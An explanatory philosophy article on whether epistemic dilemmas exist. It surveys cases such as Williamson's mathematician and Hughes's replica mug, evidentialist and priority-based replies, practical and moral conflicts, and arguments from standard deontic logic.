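# Arguments that epistemic dilemmas do not exist

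## What an epistemic dilemma would be

An epistemic dilemma is a situation in which a person breaks some requirement on belief whatever attitude they take towards a claim. The idea is modelled on moral dilemmas, situations in which every available action is wrong. Philosophers have long argued about moral dilemmas, but epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, took up the parallel question much later. Those who think epistemic dilemmas exist are called dilemmists, and those who deny it are called anti-dilemmists.

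In *Epistemological Ambivalence*, Timothy Williamson describes a fairly ordinary case that looks like an epistemic dilemma. A competent mathematician proves a surprising theorem and shows her proof to several distinguished senior colleagues. They all tell her that it contains a subtle fallacy. She cannot quite follow their explanations. In fact, the proof is valid, and the only mistakes are in their objections. What should she believe about her proof?

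If she believes that the proof is valid, she seems to dismiss the testimony of people who know the field better than she does, but if she believes that it is invalid, she seems to disregard the proof itself, in which she can find no flaw. She could suspend judgment to avoid misjudging, but the proof does establish the theorem, and staying neutral still gives it too little weight. Moving to degrees of confidence doesn't obviously help either because, as Williamson points out, a middling degree of confidence can be just as unjustified as an extreme one. For example, 50 per cent confidence looks much too low for a theorem of which she has a valid proof, and perhaps too high for a result that every expert she asked has rejected.

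Williamson does not conclude that the mathematician is in a dilemma. The story leaves out how complicated the proof is, how many colleagues she asked and how good they are. Once those details are filled in, there may be a right attitude for her to take. As described, the case feels like a dilemma to her and to the philosopher who imagines being in her place.

### Attitudes, requirements and blame

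A doxastic attitude is a stance towards a claim. The three traditional attitudes are belief, disbelief (believing that the claim is false) and suspension of judgment, which is neither believing nor disbelieving a claim that one has considered. Someone who has never wondered whether the number of tiles on a certain roof is even has no attitude towards that claim, and so has not suspended judgment about it. Not every author makes this distinction in the same way. Wagner (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemma and Epistemic Conflict*, notes that an early and much-cited definition of a dilemma seems to use "withholding judgment" for the mere absence of belief and disbelief. Many epistemologists also work with credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1. The mathematician who settles on 50 per cent has a credence of 0.5.

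An epistemic requirement is something one must do or avoid in belief to be faultless from the point of view of rationality, evidence or knowledge. *Dilemmic Epistemology* (Nick Hughes, 2017), a defence of dilemmas, contrasts what a person must do with what is merely advisable, or admirable but beyond the call of duty. An attitude is permissible if holding it breaks no requirement, and it is required only if every alternative breaks one. In principle, several attitudes to the same claim might be permissible at once. A dilemma is a situation with no permissible attitude, so to show that a case is not a dilemma, an anti-dilemmist has to find only one, even if it is unattractive. If the mathematician suspends judgment, for example, she misses out on knowing that her theorem is true, but that loss does not by itself mean she has broken a requirement.

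Evaluating a belief is also different from evaluating the person who holds it. In Hughes's main example, you open the dishwasher to get your favourite mug and see what looks like it on the rack where you left it. But a thief took the mug during the night and left an identical-looking replica, so your belief that your mug is in the dishwasher is false. If there is a requirement to believe only what is true, you have broken it, though no reasonable person would blame you. Hughes says that you have an excellent excuse and adds that "only wrongdoing needs excusing". Many epistemologists reason in the opposite direction. They say that you are beyond criticism, so you did nothing wrong, and so there was no such requirement. Much of the later argument depends on which of these inferences is sound. A dilemmist can say that someone will do wrong whatever they believe without saying that they will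 deserve blame for it.

### The two forms a dilemma can take

The mug also illustrates one of the two forms of dilemma, in which the same attitude is both required and forbidden. Everything you can see supports the belief that your mug is in the dishwasher, and Hughes argues that it would be irrational not to form it. But the belief is false, so forming it breaks the requirement to believe only truths, while not forming it breaks the requirement to be rational. Hughes holds that neither requirement outweighs the other, and that there is nothing more to say about what you ought to believe.

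In the other form, every attitude is forbidden, but none is required. John Turri gave an example in 2012, which Hughes retells in *Epistemic Dilemmas*, a guide to the literature. A hundred eminent mathematicians have spent hours discussing whether certain axioms entail a certain claim. A poll-taker waits outside, with no evidence on the question except what they will say as they leave. Each of them says only that one should not suspend judgment. The poll-taker then has expert advice against suspending judgment, but no evidence for believing or disbelieving that the axioms entail the claim. Turri calls this an "impasse" and keeps the word "dilemma" for cases where one both should and should not believe something. Wagner and Hughes use "dilemma" for both.

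The two forms rest on different assumptions. A case like the mug needs a positive duty to believe something, and some philosophers doubt that anyone ever has such a duty. Turri's case needs only prohibitions, but they must cover every option. Having no attitude at all is a fourth option alongside the usual three, and unless something rules it out, the poll-taker can escape the dilemma by not taking up the question. Hughes rules it out by stipulating that the mathematicians advise against that too. Wagner thinks that dilemmists in general owe an explanation of why the person cannot opt out, and that people are usually trapped by their own strong motivation to find the answer. Questions of belief rarely carry a threat like the one in William Styron's novel, where Sophie has to choose which of her two children will live because both will die if she refuses.

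This leads Wagner to distinguish a person's situation from their state of mind. In one of her examples, Carl, a hospital worker, has symptoms of COVID-19. He gets the last available test, but the sample is lost or contaminated, and no more kits will arrive for two weeks. He badly wants to know whether he is infected and keeps looking for clues, but he cannot find out. Wagner calls this state "epistemic conflict". Carl is not in a dilemma, because his evidence is insufficient and he may suspend judgment and stay at home as a precaution. The person with the replica mug, by contrast, is untroubled but, if Hughes is right, in a dilemma. The mathematician's sense of being torn is therefore weak evidence that she is in a dilemma. Like Carl, she might have a permissible attitude open to her that she finds hard to adopt.

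### Disagreement about the word

Authors who have settled what they think of a case can still disagree over whether to call it a dilemma. Hughes doubts that a single strict definition would help and arranges theories along a spectrum instead. In a paradigm dilemma, epistemic norms prohibit every option and no option is better than the others. According to "straightforwardly dilemmic" theories, some situations are exactly like this. According to "non-dilemmic" theories, apparent dilemmas are not dilemma-like at all once they are properly understood. The theories Hughes calls "dilemmish" fall in between, because on these theories the conflict is real but lacks at least one feature of the paradigm.

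The mathematician's case shows how the positions differ. A straightforward dilemmist would say that she ought to accept her proof and also ought not to accept it. Someone at the opposite end might say that her colleagues' testimony means the proof no longer supports the result for her, so she should suspend judgment, or that a valid proof is decisive and she should stand by it. The positions in between are more varied. Someone might hold that both requirements are genuine but breaking one is worse, that she ought to accept the proof in one sense of "ought" and ought not to in another, or that one of the norms only classifies beliefs as good or bad, without settling what anyone ought to believe.

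David Christensen holds that evidence of one's own unreliability can make two genuine requirements conflict, and that it is then less irrational to give up the belief in question than to keep it. He calls this a dilemma. Mona Simion doesn't use the term when one norm takes priority over the other. Hughes regards this as a verbal disagreement, and concedes that his own earlier papers used the word in the narrower sense. Knoks argues in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* that the ideals of rationality do conflict in such cases, but that this shows its requirements are not strict rules, rather than that people face dilemmas. Because the definitions differ, an argument that one requirement always takes priority would, if it worked, rule out dilemmas in Simion's sense but not in Christensen's.

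### From moral to epistemic dilemmas

The moral debate goes back to Plato. In the *Republic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts, Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. Debts matter, but Socrates has no doubt about what to do in this case. Jean-Paul Sartre later described a harder one, in which a student is torn between leaving home to fight fascism and staying with his mother, who depends on him for comfort. Kant, Mill and Ross all held that some morally acceptable course is always open. Bernard Williams (1965) and Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) argued against this, partly because a decent person would feel guilty after either choice. Marcus also answered the charge that a moral code which allows dilemmas must be inconsistent.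 On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them.

Epistemologists came to the subject through puzzle cases. In 1987 Roy Sorensen discussed what to think when one has evidence that one will believe a claim only if it is false. Richard Foley (1991) considered a case in which a person has adequate evidence for a belief, but forming the belief would destroy that evidence. Douglas Odegard (1993) imagined a runner who has compelling evidence that he will win a race but knows that if he believes it, he will grow overconfident and lose. Earl Conee replied the following year, in "Against an Epistemic Dilemma", that suspending judgment is the way out of such a predicament. These exchanges about particular cases did not grow into a general debate for some time. As late as 2017, Hughes wrote that the question had received little attention.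 He complained that John Gibbons, who had raised the dilemmist answer almost in passing a few years earlier, had dismissed it as "absurd" without giving an argument against it.

Routledge published McCain, Stapleford and Steup's collection *Epistemic Dilemmas* in 2021, with a 2022 copyright date. Its fifteen chapters include Conee's "Epistemic Dilemmas Denied" and Christensen's "Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas". Two more collections followed in 2026. Schmidt and Grajner's *Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Normativity* contains twelve papers, some of which extend the question to groups and to conditions of oppression. *Essays on Epistemic Dilemmas*, edited by Hughes and published by Oxford University Press, contains seventeen essays and includes Williamson's mathematician among its opening examples.

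### What is at stake, and two ways of saying no

Much of epistemology consists of proposing norms for belief and testing them on cases. Sometimes two norms that both look right conflict, or a single norm is impossible to follow. Philosophers can then drop or amend a norm, or they can keep the norms and conclude that people sometimes cannot satisfy them. In the mug example, an anti-dilemmist who thinks that rationality requires you to believe that your mug is in the dishwasher can infer that there is no requirement to believe only truths. Hughes once rejected a norm in this way, on the grounds that dilemmas are impossible, and his guide lists two of his own papers among those of his opponents. A dilemmist can't make that inference. Alex Worsnip, who works on conflicts between requirements of rationality, worries that if any two norms can conflict and both be correct, philosophers lose one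 of their main ways of showing that a proposed norm is false.

Hughes thinks this disagreement reflects a wider one about epistemic norms. On one view, people can always tell what the norms require, use them for guidance and comply with them, and those who fall short are generally to blame. On the other view, none of this has to be true. The two views imply the same verdicts about most beliefs, but the first rules out dilemmas, while the second may well allow them.

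Anti-dilemmists defend their position in two ways. Some argue from premises about what it is to be under an obligation, or what norms are for, that dilemmas are impossible in principle. Such an argument, if sound, covers even cases that nobody has thought of yet, but it need not show which attitude the mathematician may take towards her proof, only that there is one. Others go through the supposed dilemmas and argue that each leaves a permissible attitude. They have to say what the mathematician may believe and why neither her proof nor her colleagues' testimony counts decisively against it. Their conclusion covers only the cases they have examined, and Hughes's guide already lists seven kinds. A single case in which every attempt to find a permissible attitude failed would also be evidence against the premises of the general arguments, however plausible those premises seem on their own.

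## When conflicting reasons or norms do not amount to a dilemma

Evidentialism provides a short general argument against epistemic dilemmas. Evidentialists hold that your attitude to a claim should fit your total evidence. If rationality requires nothing else, and some attitude always fits, then you always have a permissible attitude to take.

Feldman and Conee gave the view its standard form in *Evidentialism* (1985). They hold that a person's attitude to a claim is justified at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence they have then. For example, someone who looks at a green lawn in broad daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of her. Nobody's evidence favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so everyone should suspend judgment about that. Anyone who has tasted sugar is justified in disbelieving that it is sour. They add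 that people epistemically ought to have the attitudes that fit their evidence, so their principle covers requirements as well as justification.

Their targets were rival theories of justification, not dilemmists, but it is easy to build an argument against dilemmas from this material:

1. The only thing rationality requires of your attitude to a claim is that it fit your total evidence.
2. Whatever the claim and whatever your total evidence, at least one attitude fits.
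3. So for every claim, you have at least one attitude available that breaks no requirement of rationality.

The second premise is plausible because suspending judgment covers the cases in which the evidence is balanced or missing. Conflict within the evidence is no objection, since you have to respond to the evidence as a whole and not to each item separately. The mathematician, for example, has to respond to what her proof and her colleagues' testimony support together. That evidence might even support more than one attitude. In "Evidence Can Be Permissive", a reply to Roger White, Thomas Kelly denies that a body of evidence always singles out one rational attitude to a claim. If he is right, people sometimes have several ways to comply, whereas in a dilemma they have none.

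The first premise is more contentious, because of the word "only". Feldman and Conee defend something close to it against Hilary Kornblith, who thinks that justification also depends on how responsibly a person has inquired. Kornblith's example is a headstrong young physicist so absorbed in his own success that he doesn't hear a senior colleague's devastating objection to his theory. Feldman and Conee reply that if the objection never reached him, his evidence is the same as before and so is his justification. He lacks intellectual integrity, but that is a fault in him, not in his belief. An evidentialist can try to reclassify other proposed requirements in the same way, as standards for people or for inquiry. This is harder to do with a requirement to believe only truths, since that is a standard for beliefs.

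Even if we grant both premises, the argument has three gaps. First, it covers only one claim at a time. Each of a person's attitudes might fit the evidence while the whole set violates a further requirement, such as consistency. Second, some evidence is about what the evidence supports. As Knoks points out, the requirement to follow one's total evidence can then conflict with the requirement to keep one's attitudes in line with one's opinions about what they should be. Third, forming a belief can change the evidence, so an attitude may fit the evidence before a person adopts it but not afterwards. Many of the alleged dilemmas in the literature depend on one of these gaps.

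The premises show that some attitude would comply with the requirement, but not that this attitude is "available" in the sense that the person can adopt it. Feldman and Conee accept that the fitting attitude might in principle be beyond normal human abilities. They compare it to an "A" that most students on a course cannot get, and to standards of artistic excellence that nobody can meet.

### Simion's definitions

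Mona Simion (2024) gives an argument that does not depend on evidentialism. In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, she asks when a conflict between norms counts as a dilemma. She starts with a simple definition and narrows it each time a case shows that it is too broad. The question matters to her because she treats justification as a kind of obligation, and critics might worry that such a view produces dilemmas everywhere.

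Simion's first definition of a dilemma is a situation in which a person has only two courses of action and each violates a norm. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, and on the way you see a child drowning. You will either break the promise or let the child drown, so the definition applies, but it is clear what you should do, because the norm of saving lives overrides the norm of keeping promises. In the epistemic version, Simion's four-year-old hears her coughing and says she has a cold, while her doctor says it is bronchitis. This is a case of rebutting defeat, in which the reasons against believing that she has a cold outweigh the reasons for it. If two equally reliable doctors disagreed, neither would outweigh the other, and she should suspend judgment.

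A reason can also lose its force without being outweighed. If someone tells you when your train leaves and you then discover that he is a compulsive liar, you learn that his word is worthless as evidence, but not that the train leaves at some other time. This is undercutting defeat, and again you know what to do, which is not to rely on what he told you.

Simion's second definition excludes both kinds of case by counting only "active" norms, those that still have force once you have taken everything relevant into account. But she thinks two active norms can conflict without producing a dilemma. In her example, George, who habitually breaks his promises, has promised to call his colleague Anna at a precise time on Thursday. That day he looks at his watch and decides to take a nap first, expecting to be thirty or forty minutes late at most. His watch is fast, so when he wakes up and calls Anna,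 it is exactly the time he promised.

George has kept his promise, but he has not done what a promise-keeper would do. A promise-keeper with the same watch would have called too early, when it showed the agreed time. So George could not satisfy both the norm "keep your promises" and the norm "do what a promise-keeper would do", and Simion thinks he would have deserved blame for breaking either. But the second norm derives from the first, and she argues that the first therefore takes priority. As evidence, she says that people would describe George as morally lucky. She thinks they would describe the outcome neutrally if the two norms had equal priority, and negatively if the derivative norm took priority.

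That evidence is weaker than it looks. Calling George lucky means that things turned out well considering how he behaved, which doesn't imply that he was permitted to take the nap. Simion herself holds that the norm he broke was active and that he is open to blame. So the example may show that one norm ranks above the other without showing that George had a faultless option.

In Simion's final definition, a person faces a genuine dilemma when she has only two available courses of action, each violates a norm, and neither norm takes precedence over the other. One norm can take precedence by outweighing the other, by undercutting it, or by being the norm from which the other derives. Sophie's choice between her children qualifies. Whichever child she gives up, she violates the same norm against putting her child's life in danger, and the two violations are equally bad.

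Sophie can also refuse to choose, but Simion sets this option aside because both children would then die. She excludes it because it is worse than the other options, not because it is unavailable. Her definition of an epistemic dilemma makes this explicit. Believing, disbelieving and suspending must each violate a norm, and the norm against one of them must be weightier than the norms against the other two, which must be tied. If all three are tied, she calls the situation a trilemma. Most apparent dilemmas are weakest on suspension, because they need an epistemic reason against suspending that is at least as strong as the reasons against believing and disbelieving. Simion tries to construct such a case from testimony, but she isn't convinced that it works.

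Simion applies this to the mathematician with an argument by cases. If the colleagues' testimony weakens the support that the proof provides, the remaining support will favour belief, suspension or disbelief, depending on how weighty the testimony is. Some philosophers, however, think that such testimony cannot defeat knowledge. They rank the norm that the mathematician satisfies by knowing her theorem above any norm against ignoring evidence, so in their view she should stand by her proof. In the remaining case, where there is no defeat and the two norms are equally weighty, Simion thinks that the mathematician should suspend judgment.

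This last step is the least secure. If one norm requires her to believe that the proof is valid and another requires her to disbelieve it, suspending judgment violates both. Suspension is faultless only if equal and opposite reasons cancel out, as they do when two equally good witnesses contradict each other. A dilemmist who thinks that the proof and the testimony generate separate requirements will deny that they cancel out.

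### Whether the best option can still be wrong

Nick Leonard uses the term "priority view" for any position on which norms really conflict but one of them takes priority. Simion uses priority to argue against dilemmas, but Christensen accepts both priority and dilemmas. *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (Christensen, 2021) argues that giving up a belief because of evidence that one is unreliable still falls short, even when it is the most rational response. Someone who is rightly sure of two claims but loses confidence in a third that follows from them is failing to respect a logical relation, and respecting such relations is part of what makes beliefs rational. Her reliability does not affect whether the two claims entail the third. Christensen borrows the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's term "resolvable dilemmas" for such cases, in which one option is the least bad but still leaves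 something to regret.

An anti-dilemmist could reply that the most rational option is by definition perfectly rational, but Christensen thinks this hides the problem instead of solving it. The same disagreement arises over moral cases. According to Simion, once the norm of saving lives overrides the lunch promise, saving the child is the only permissible thing to do. Hughes (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, imagines stopping on the way to lunch to help a stranger who is having a severe asthma attack. He describes this as a case in which you violate an obligation whatever you do, even though it is clear what you should do. Simion and Hughes agree about how to act but disagree about whether breaking an overridden promise still wrongs someone.

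When ordinary evidence is outweighed, a belief that goes against it does not seem defective. If Simion believes her doctor, for example, nobody would call her belief even slightly flawed because her four-year-old disagrees. Anti-dilemmists can therefore use rebutting and undercutting defeat as models of how a conflict can disappear. Christensen claims that logical requirements are different, because evidence about the reasoner does not weaken the logical relation. The main question is whether the losing side in a conflict is a reason, which can lose its force, or a standard that still applies.

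Hughes attacks the priority view on different grounds, arguing that some violations cannot be ranked. In the replica mug case, if you believe that your mug is in the dishwasher, your belief is false, but there is nothing wrong with the way you form beliefs. If you refuse to believe it despite what you see, with no reason to suspect a theft, you avoid a false belief but display a bad habit of mind. The first fault concerns what your thinking produced on one occasion and the second concerns how you tend to think, and Hughes holds that no common scale can compare them. We judge the irrational person more harshly, which suggests that rationality comes first, but he also thinks that rationality has normative force only because of its connection with knowledge, which suggests that knowledge does.

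This last point exposes Hughes to an objection based on Simion's view. He treats the norm of rationality as deriving from a norm to believe only what one knows. If the more basic norm always takes priority over one that derives from it, as Simion concludes from George's case, then the mug example is a mere conflict on Hughes's own account. He could answer that derivation does not settle priority, and that our harsh judgment of the person who refuses to believe her eyes is evidence for this. But we judge George harshly too, even though he kept his promise. The lack of a common scale also does not prove that there is no ranking. Christensen points out that nobody has a general formula for weighing a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, yet people reasonably judge some theories better than others overall.

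Part of the dispute between Simion and Christensen is only about the word "dilemma", as Hughes says. But whether the best response breaks any requirement is a substantive question, and so is whether there is a best response at all. On the first question, overriding and undercutting help the anti-dilemmist much more than George's case does, because they take away the force of the losing norm, whereas the norm George breaks is still active. If every alleged dilemma were like George's, there would be no dilemmas in Simion's sense, but people still could not always avoid breaking an epistemic requirement.

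### Bribes, threats and practical reasons

Some conflicts set an epistemic requirement against a demand of another kind. Hughes's guide describes a wealthy eccentric who offers you $100,000 to suspend judgment on whether a tree is growing out of your office floor, when you can plainly see that there isn't one. In a second version, a kidnapper will execute a captive unless you suspend judgment. Feldman and Conee take a more ordinary case from John Heil. Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband Burt is seeing another woman. If she comes to believe it, her behaviour will lead to a divorce, and she would be better off if the marriage survived. Feldman and Conee conclude that she epistemically ought to believe it and prudentially ought not to.

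Anti-dilemmists deny that these are epistemic dilemmas because each case leaves open an attitude that breaks no epistemic requirement. If you disbelieve that there is a tree in your office, you lose the money, but your disbelief is epistemically faultless. Simion makes the same point about a gunman who threatens to kill you for suspending judgment on a claim when your evidence is evenly balanced. All things considered, you should believe something at random to save your life, but epistemically you should suspend. The threat is not evidence, so it cannot be the epistemic reason against suspending that her definition requires.

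Christensen draws a different lesson from a similar example of Robert Nozick's. A mother has excellent evidence that her son committed a horrendous crime, and excellent reason to think that believing it would destroy her emotionally. If she has some way of making herself believe that he is innocent, she will be irrational in one way or another whether or not she uses it. Christensen concedes that this is not a conflict between epistemic norms, but he thinks that if people already have to live with impossible combinations of demands, it should be less shocking to find some within epistemology. An anti-dilemmist can accept what he says about the mother but deny that it makes dilemmas within epistemology less surprising. Two independent sets of standards can easily conflict, but it takes a further argument to show that one set conflicts with itself.

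Scott Stapleford and Kevin McCain distinguish three kinds of case in *Epistemic Dilemmas, Epistemic Quasi-Dilemmas, and Quasi-Epistemic Dilemmas* (Stapleford and McCain, 2021). In an "epistemic dilemma", someone would have an epistemic duty to believe a claim and also an epistemic duty not to. They argue that this never happens, because nobody ever has an epistemic duty to take a particular attitude to a particular claim. In an "epistemic quasi-dilemma", the evidence would conflict without singling out one justified attitude. They think there are none of these either, since all such conflicts can in principle be resolved. But they allow that there may be "quasi-epistemic dilemmas", in which a person's moral or practical obligations to do things that matter epistemically are incompatible. A doctor who has promised two patients to study their test results within the hour, but has time for only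 one, might be an example, since the doctor's failure will be a broken promise rather than a faulty belief.

Whether the bribe and the threat are dilemmas of any kind depends on whether there are practical reasons for belief. In *Varieties of Evidentialism*, Kelly (2025) distinguishes views that philosophers often conflate under the name "evidentialism". Feldman and Conee's evidentialism is a theory of what makes a belief epistemically justified. Another view is that, strictly speaking, there are no practical reasons for belief. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, holding that only evidence justifies a belief epistemically but that $100,000 is still a reason to have it. The first view is enough to show that the bribe creates no epistemic dilemma. The second is needed only for the stronger claim that you have no reason at all to suspend judgment about the tree.

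Its defenders, including Derek Parfit and Nishi Shah, distinguish reasons to believe something from reasons to bring it about that you believe it. The money may be a good reason to visit a hypnotist, but it has no bearing on whether there is a tree in your office. Lee (2024), in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, accepts the distinction but argues that a dilemma survives it. In his example, John Doe has a 10 per cent chance of recovering from an illness, and believing that he will recover would raise it to 30 per cent. John ought to promote his survival, and his only means is to make himself believe that he will recover, so practically he ought to do that. But he can comply with epistemic rationality only if he doesn't have that belief, so Lee argues that he epistemically ought not to bring it about. Both conclusions are about the same action, so the distinction between believing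 and bringing about belief no longer removes the conflict.

Lee then argues that evidentialists have no principled way to choose between them. They can't demand that John refrain from bringing about the belief, because nobody has the right to demand that a person stop trying to survive. Nor can they demand that he bring it about, because he can't believe at will, any self-deception would be unstable, and he might reasonably prefer to face the truth and use his remaining time well.

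This argument has two problems. First, Lee thinks that evidentialists can hardly deny that John epistemically ought not to bring the belief about, but Feldman and Conee come close to denying it. They consider a sick scientist who believes against his evidence that he will recover, and whose belief helps him to live and do more research. Their principle implies that the belief is unjustified when he adopts it, but they say that it "does not counsel against adopting such beliefs" for such ends. A standard for evaluating beliefs need not also be a standard for the actions that cause them. Second, if nobody can demand that John bring about the belief or that he refrain, it seems that he may do either. That would be a permission, which is the opposite of a dilemma. Whatever one makes of his practical situation, John can satisfy every epistemic requirement by not believing that he will recover.

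### Moral demands and the costs of stereotyping

Moral conflicts are harder to keep outside epistemology. Hughes adapts a real incident that Tamar Gendler (2011) discussed. Patricia knows that all the staff at her upper-class Washington club are black and that almost all the members are white. When a black man walks into the lounge, she concludes that he must be a member of staff. Her statistics seem to support the belief, but it also seems to wrong him. Gendler holds that epistemic rationality sometimes requires people to hold morally wrong beliefs, and that morality sometimes requires them to be epistemically irrational.

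One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that statistics alone can justify an outright belief. Patricia could then have a high credence that the man works there without believing that he does. Another is to accept moral encroachment, the view that if it is immoral to believe something, it is not epistemically rational to believe it either. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder support this view with the example of a recovering alcoholic who comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on him. His spouse concludes that he has been drinking, and he feels wronged, although the evidence seems to support her. If morality affects what she may rationally believe, epistemology and morality no longer conflict. But an anti-dilemmist who accepts moral encroachment has to give up the argument from total evidence, because evidence alone would no longer determine which attitude is rational. Feldman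 and Conee instead accept the conflict and say that even vicious beliefs that lead to vicious acts can be epistemically justified.

Stereotyping also raises a purely epistemic problem. Gendler and Katherine Puddifoot argue that stereotyping is epistemically harmful. People who stereotype notice and remember selectively, read ambiguous behaviour as confirming the stereotype, and give testimony less weight than it deserves. But according to Gendler, avoiding stereotypes can be epistemically harmful too. Suppressing an implicit bias takes effort, which leaves less capacity for other thinking and leads to mistakes. And where a stereotype reflects a real statistical difference, ignoring it means neglecting base rates, the background frequencies that should inform a judgment about an individual case.

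Most of the replies that Hughes surveys dispute the psychological claims. Joshua Mugg argues that the mental effort may be good for people in the long run, as exercise is for a muscle. Alex Madva argues that people can learn to call on a stereotype only when it is relevant, and so avoid the exhaustion and the neglect of base rates. Charles Lassiter and Nathan Ballantyne suggest changing people's surroundings for the same purpose. Puddifoot herself thinks that the benefits of not stereotyping often outweigh the costs. If any of these replies is right, the conflict is avoidable or has a best resolution, at least in many cases. That conclusion depends on facts about human minds, not on the nature of epistemic norms.

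An evidentialist can reply more generally that having bad effects is not the same as violating an epistemic norm. Feldman and Conee deny that the justified attitude always has the best epistemic consequences, as the example of the sick scientist shows. If suppressing a bias this morning makes you worse at arithmetic this afternoon, that bad effect doesn't make this morning's beliefs unjustified.

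This handles the mistakes caused by tiredness better than the others. Neglecting base rates and giving too little weight to testimony are themselves failures to respond to one's evidence, and Hughes notes that one can restate the problem as a conflict between norms against each. Still, the norms are compatible. Someone with a better mind could use the statistics and also give a person's testimony its proper weight, and for each claim about that person, some attitude would fit everything she knew. But actual people may be unable to do both at once. Feldman and Conee would say that the standard still applies to them, just as the standard for an "A" still applies when nobody in the class can meet it. On that view, people who can't avoid both faults will break an epistemic requirement whatever they do. To avoid this result, an anti-dilemmist would have to add that nobody is required to do what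 they cannot do.

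## The argument from the logic of obligation

Most people would readily accept a few principles about obligation, such as "ought implies can". Together, they seem to rule out epistemic dilemmas before we examine any cases. Moral philosophers have argued about these principles since the 1960s, and the argument based on them applies to belief almost unchanged.

The principles belong to standard deontic logic, the textbook system for reasoning about what people ought to do and what they may do. It adds two symbols to ordinary logic. O(A) means that you ought to do A, in the sense of a requirement, and P(A) means that you may do A. Here A can be an action, such as paying a debt, or a state, such as believing that it is raining. Five principles matter:

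- **Duality:** you may do A if and only if it is not the case that you ought not to do A.
- **Ought implies may:** if you ought to do A, you may do A.
- **Closure under entailment:** if doing A entails doing C, and you ought to do A, then you ought to do C.
- **Agglomeration:** if you ought to do A and you ought to do C, then you ought to do both A and C.
- **Ought implies can:** if you ought to do A, you can do A.

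The "can" in the last principle may be as weak as logical possibility. Closure and agglomeration apply to attitudes, not to the claims they are about. If you ought to suspend judgment on a claim, closure implies that you ought not to believe it, because suspending entails not believing. Closure does not imply that you ought to believe everything your beliefs entail.

### Three derivations

Suppose that Hughes is right about the replica mug, and let B stand for your believing that your mug is in the dishwasher. Then O(B) and O(not-B) are both true. These don't contradict each other, because the negation of "you ought to believe it" is "it is not the case that you ought to believe it", which a dilemmist never says. To derive a contradiction or some other absurdity, an anti-dilemmist needs the principles above. Hughes sets out three ways to do this.

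The explosion argument leads to the conclusion that you ought to do everything:

1. O(B). (assumption)
2. O(not-B). (assumption)
3. O(B and not-B). (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration)
4. "B and not-B" entails that you shave your head. (in classical logic, a contradiction entails everything)
5. O(you shave your head). (from 3 and 4, by closure)

The permission argument leads to a contradiction, and it needs neither agglomeration nor closure:

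1. O(B). (assumption)
2. O(not-B). (assumption)
3. P(B). (from 1, by ought implies may)
4. It is not the case that O(not-B). (from 3, by duality)

Line 4 contradicts line 2. The ability argument reaches a contradiction by another route:

1. O(B). (assumption)
2. O(not-B). (assumption)
3. O(B and not-B). (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration)
4. You cannot both believe something and not believe it.
5. It is not the case that O(B and not-B). (from 4, by ought implies can)

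Line 5 contradicts line 3.

Most of the debate about moral dilemmas has focused on the ability argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be due to the influence of Bernard Williams's 1965 essay, and calls it odd because duality and "ought implies may" are more plausibly true by definition than agglomeration and "ought implies can". Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, also argues that the most secure objections to dilemmas don't rely on agglomeration. Even E. J. Lemmon, who believed in moral dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic in which the same act could be both obligatory and forbidden would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

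A dilemmist can't escape the permission argument by describing a dilemma as a clash between two different attitudes. Suppose the mathematician's proof requires her to believe her theorem and her colleagues' testimony requires her to suspend judgment. By closure, she ought not to believe the theorem, and the permission argument applies as before.

### When every attitude is forbidden

Turri's poll-taker, by contrast, has no attitude that he ought to take. He ought not to believe the claim about the axioms, but he also ought not to disbelieve it, suspend judgment or ignore the question. The permission argument, applied to the ban on believing, shows only that he may refrain from believing, and so that it is not the case that he ought to believe. This doesn't produce a contradiction, because the case includes no obligation to believe. The same goes for the other three options.

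Adding closure doesn't create a problem. If he ought not to believe, then he ought to take one of the three remaining options, and each of the other prohibitions yields a similar result. These results are all compatible. A problem arises only if we agglomerate the four prohibitions into a single requirement to take none of the four options, which he can't do. The explosion and ability arguments then apply. So the case against this form of dilemma, unlike the case against the mug, depends on agglomeration.

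Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, drew a similar conclusion about ethics. He complained that almost everyone had discussed "obligation dilemmas", in which more than one action is obligatory, and ignored "prohibition dilemmas", in which no feasible action is permissible. He argued that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger.

The number of options matters, though. In certain cases that Hughes classes as prohibition dilemmas, you have evidence that you believe a claim if and only if it is false, so believing it and not believing it are both forbidden. But in standard deontic logic, a ban on not believing is equivalent to a requirement to believe, so these cases are as vulnerable to the permission argument as the mug case is. To avoid the argument, a dilemmist has to divide the alternatives to belief more finely and hold that each is forbidden,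 as Turri does.

### Which principles to give up

Hughes keeps duality, which he considers by far the most plausible principle in the system, and rejects "ought implies may". On his view, you are both required to believe that your mug is in the dishwasher and not permitted to believe it. He follows Bas van Fraassen, who pointed out in 1973 that duality and "ought implies may" together amount to the claim that there are no dilemmas. Anyone who uses them as premises against a dilemmist therefore assumes the conclusion. Hughes adds that "ought implies may" seems natural only because most reasoning about obligations doesn't involve conflicts.

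This is a fair complaint about the permission argument, but it doesn't show that "ought implies may" is false. The principle's appeal also doesn't seem to come from any theory about dilemmas. A juror who accepts that the evidence requires her to believe a witness would be baffled if someone then asked whether she may. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, dilemmists need some independent reason to doubt whichever principle they reject, because otherwise the two sides are at a standoff.

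Hughes answers that it is reasonable to revise deontic logic in order to keep both the requirement to believe only truths and the requirement to be rational, especially since the system is already known to license bad inferences. One well-known example is the Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose a mathematician ought to correct the mistake in her proof. Correcting a mistake entails that there is one, so by closure there ought to be a mistake in her proof. But this is a reason to doubt closure, which the permission argument against the mug doesn't use, so the best-known defects of the system don't weaken that argument.

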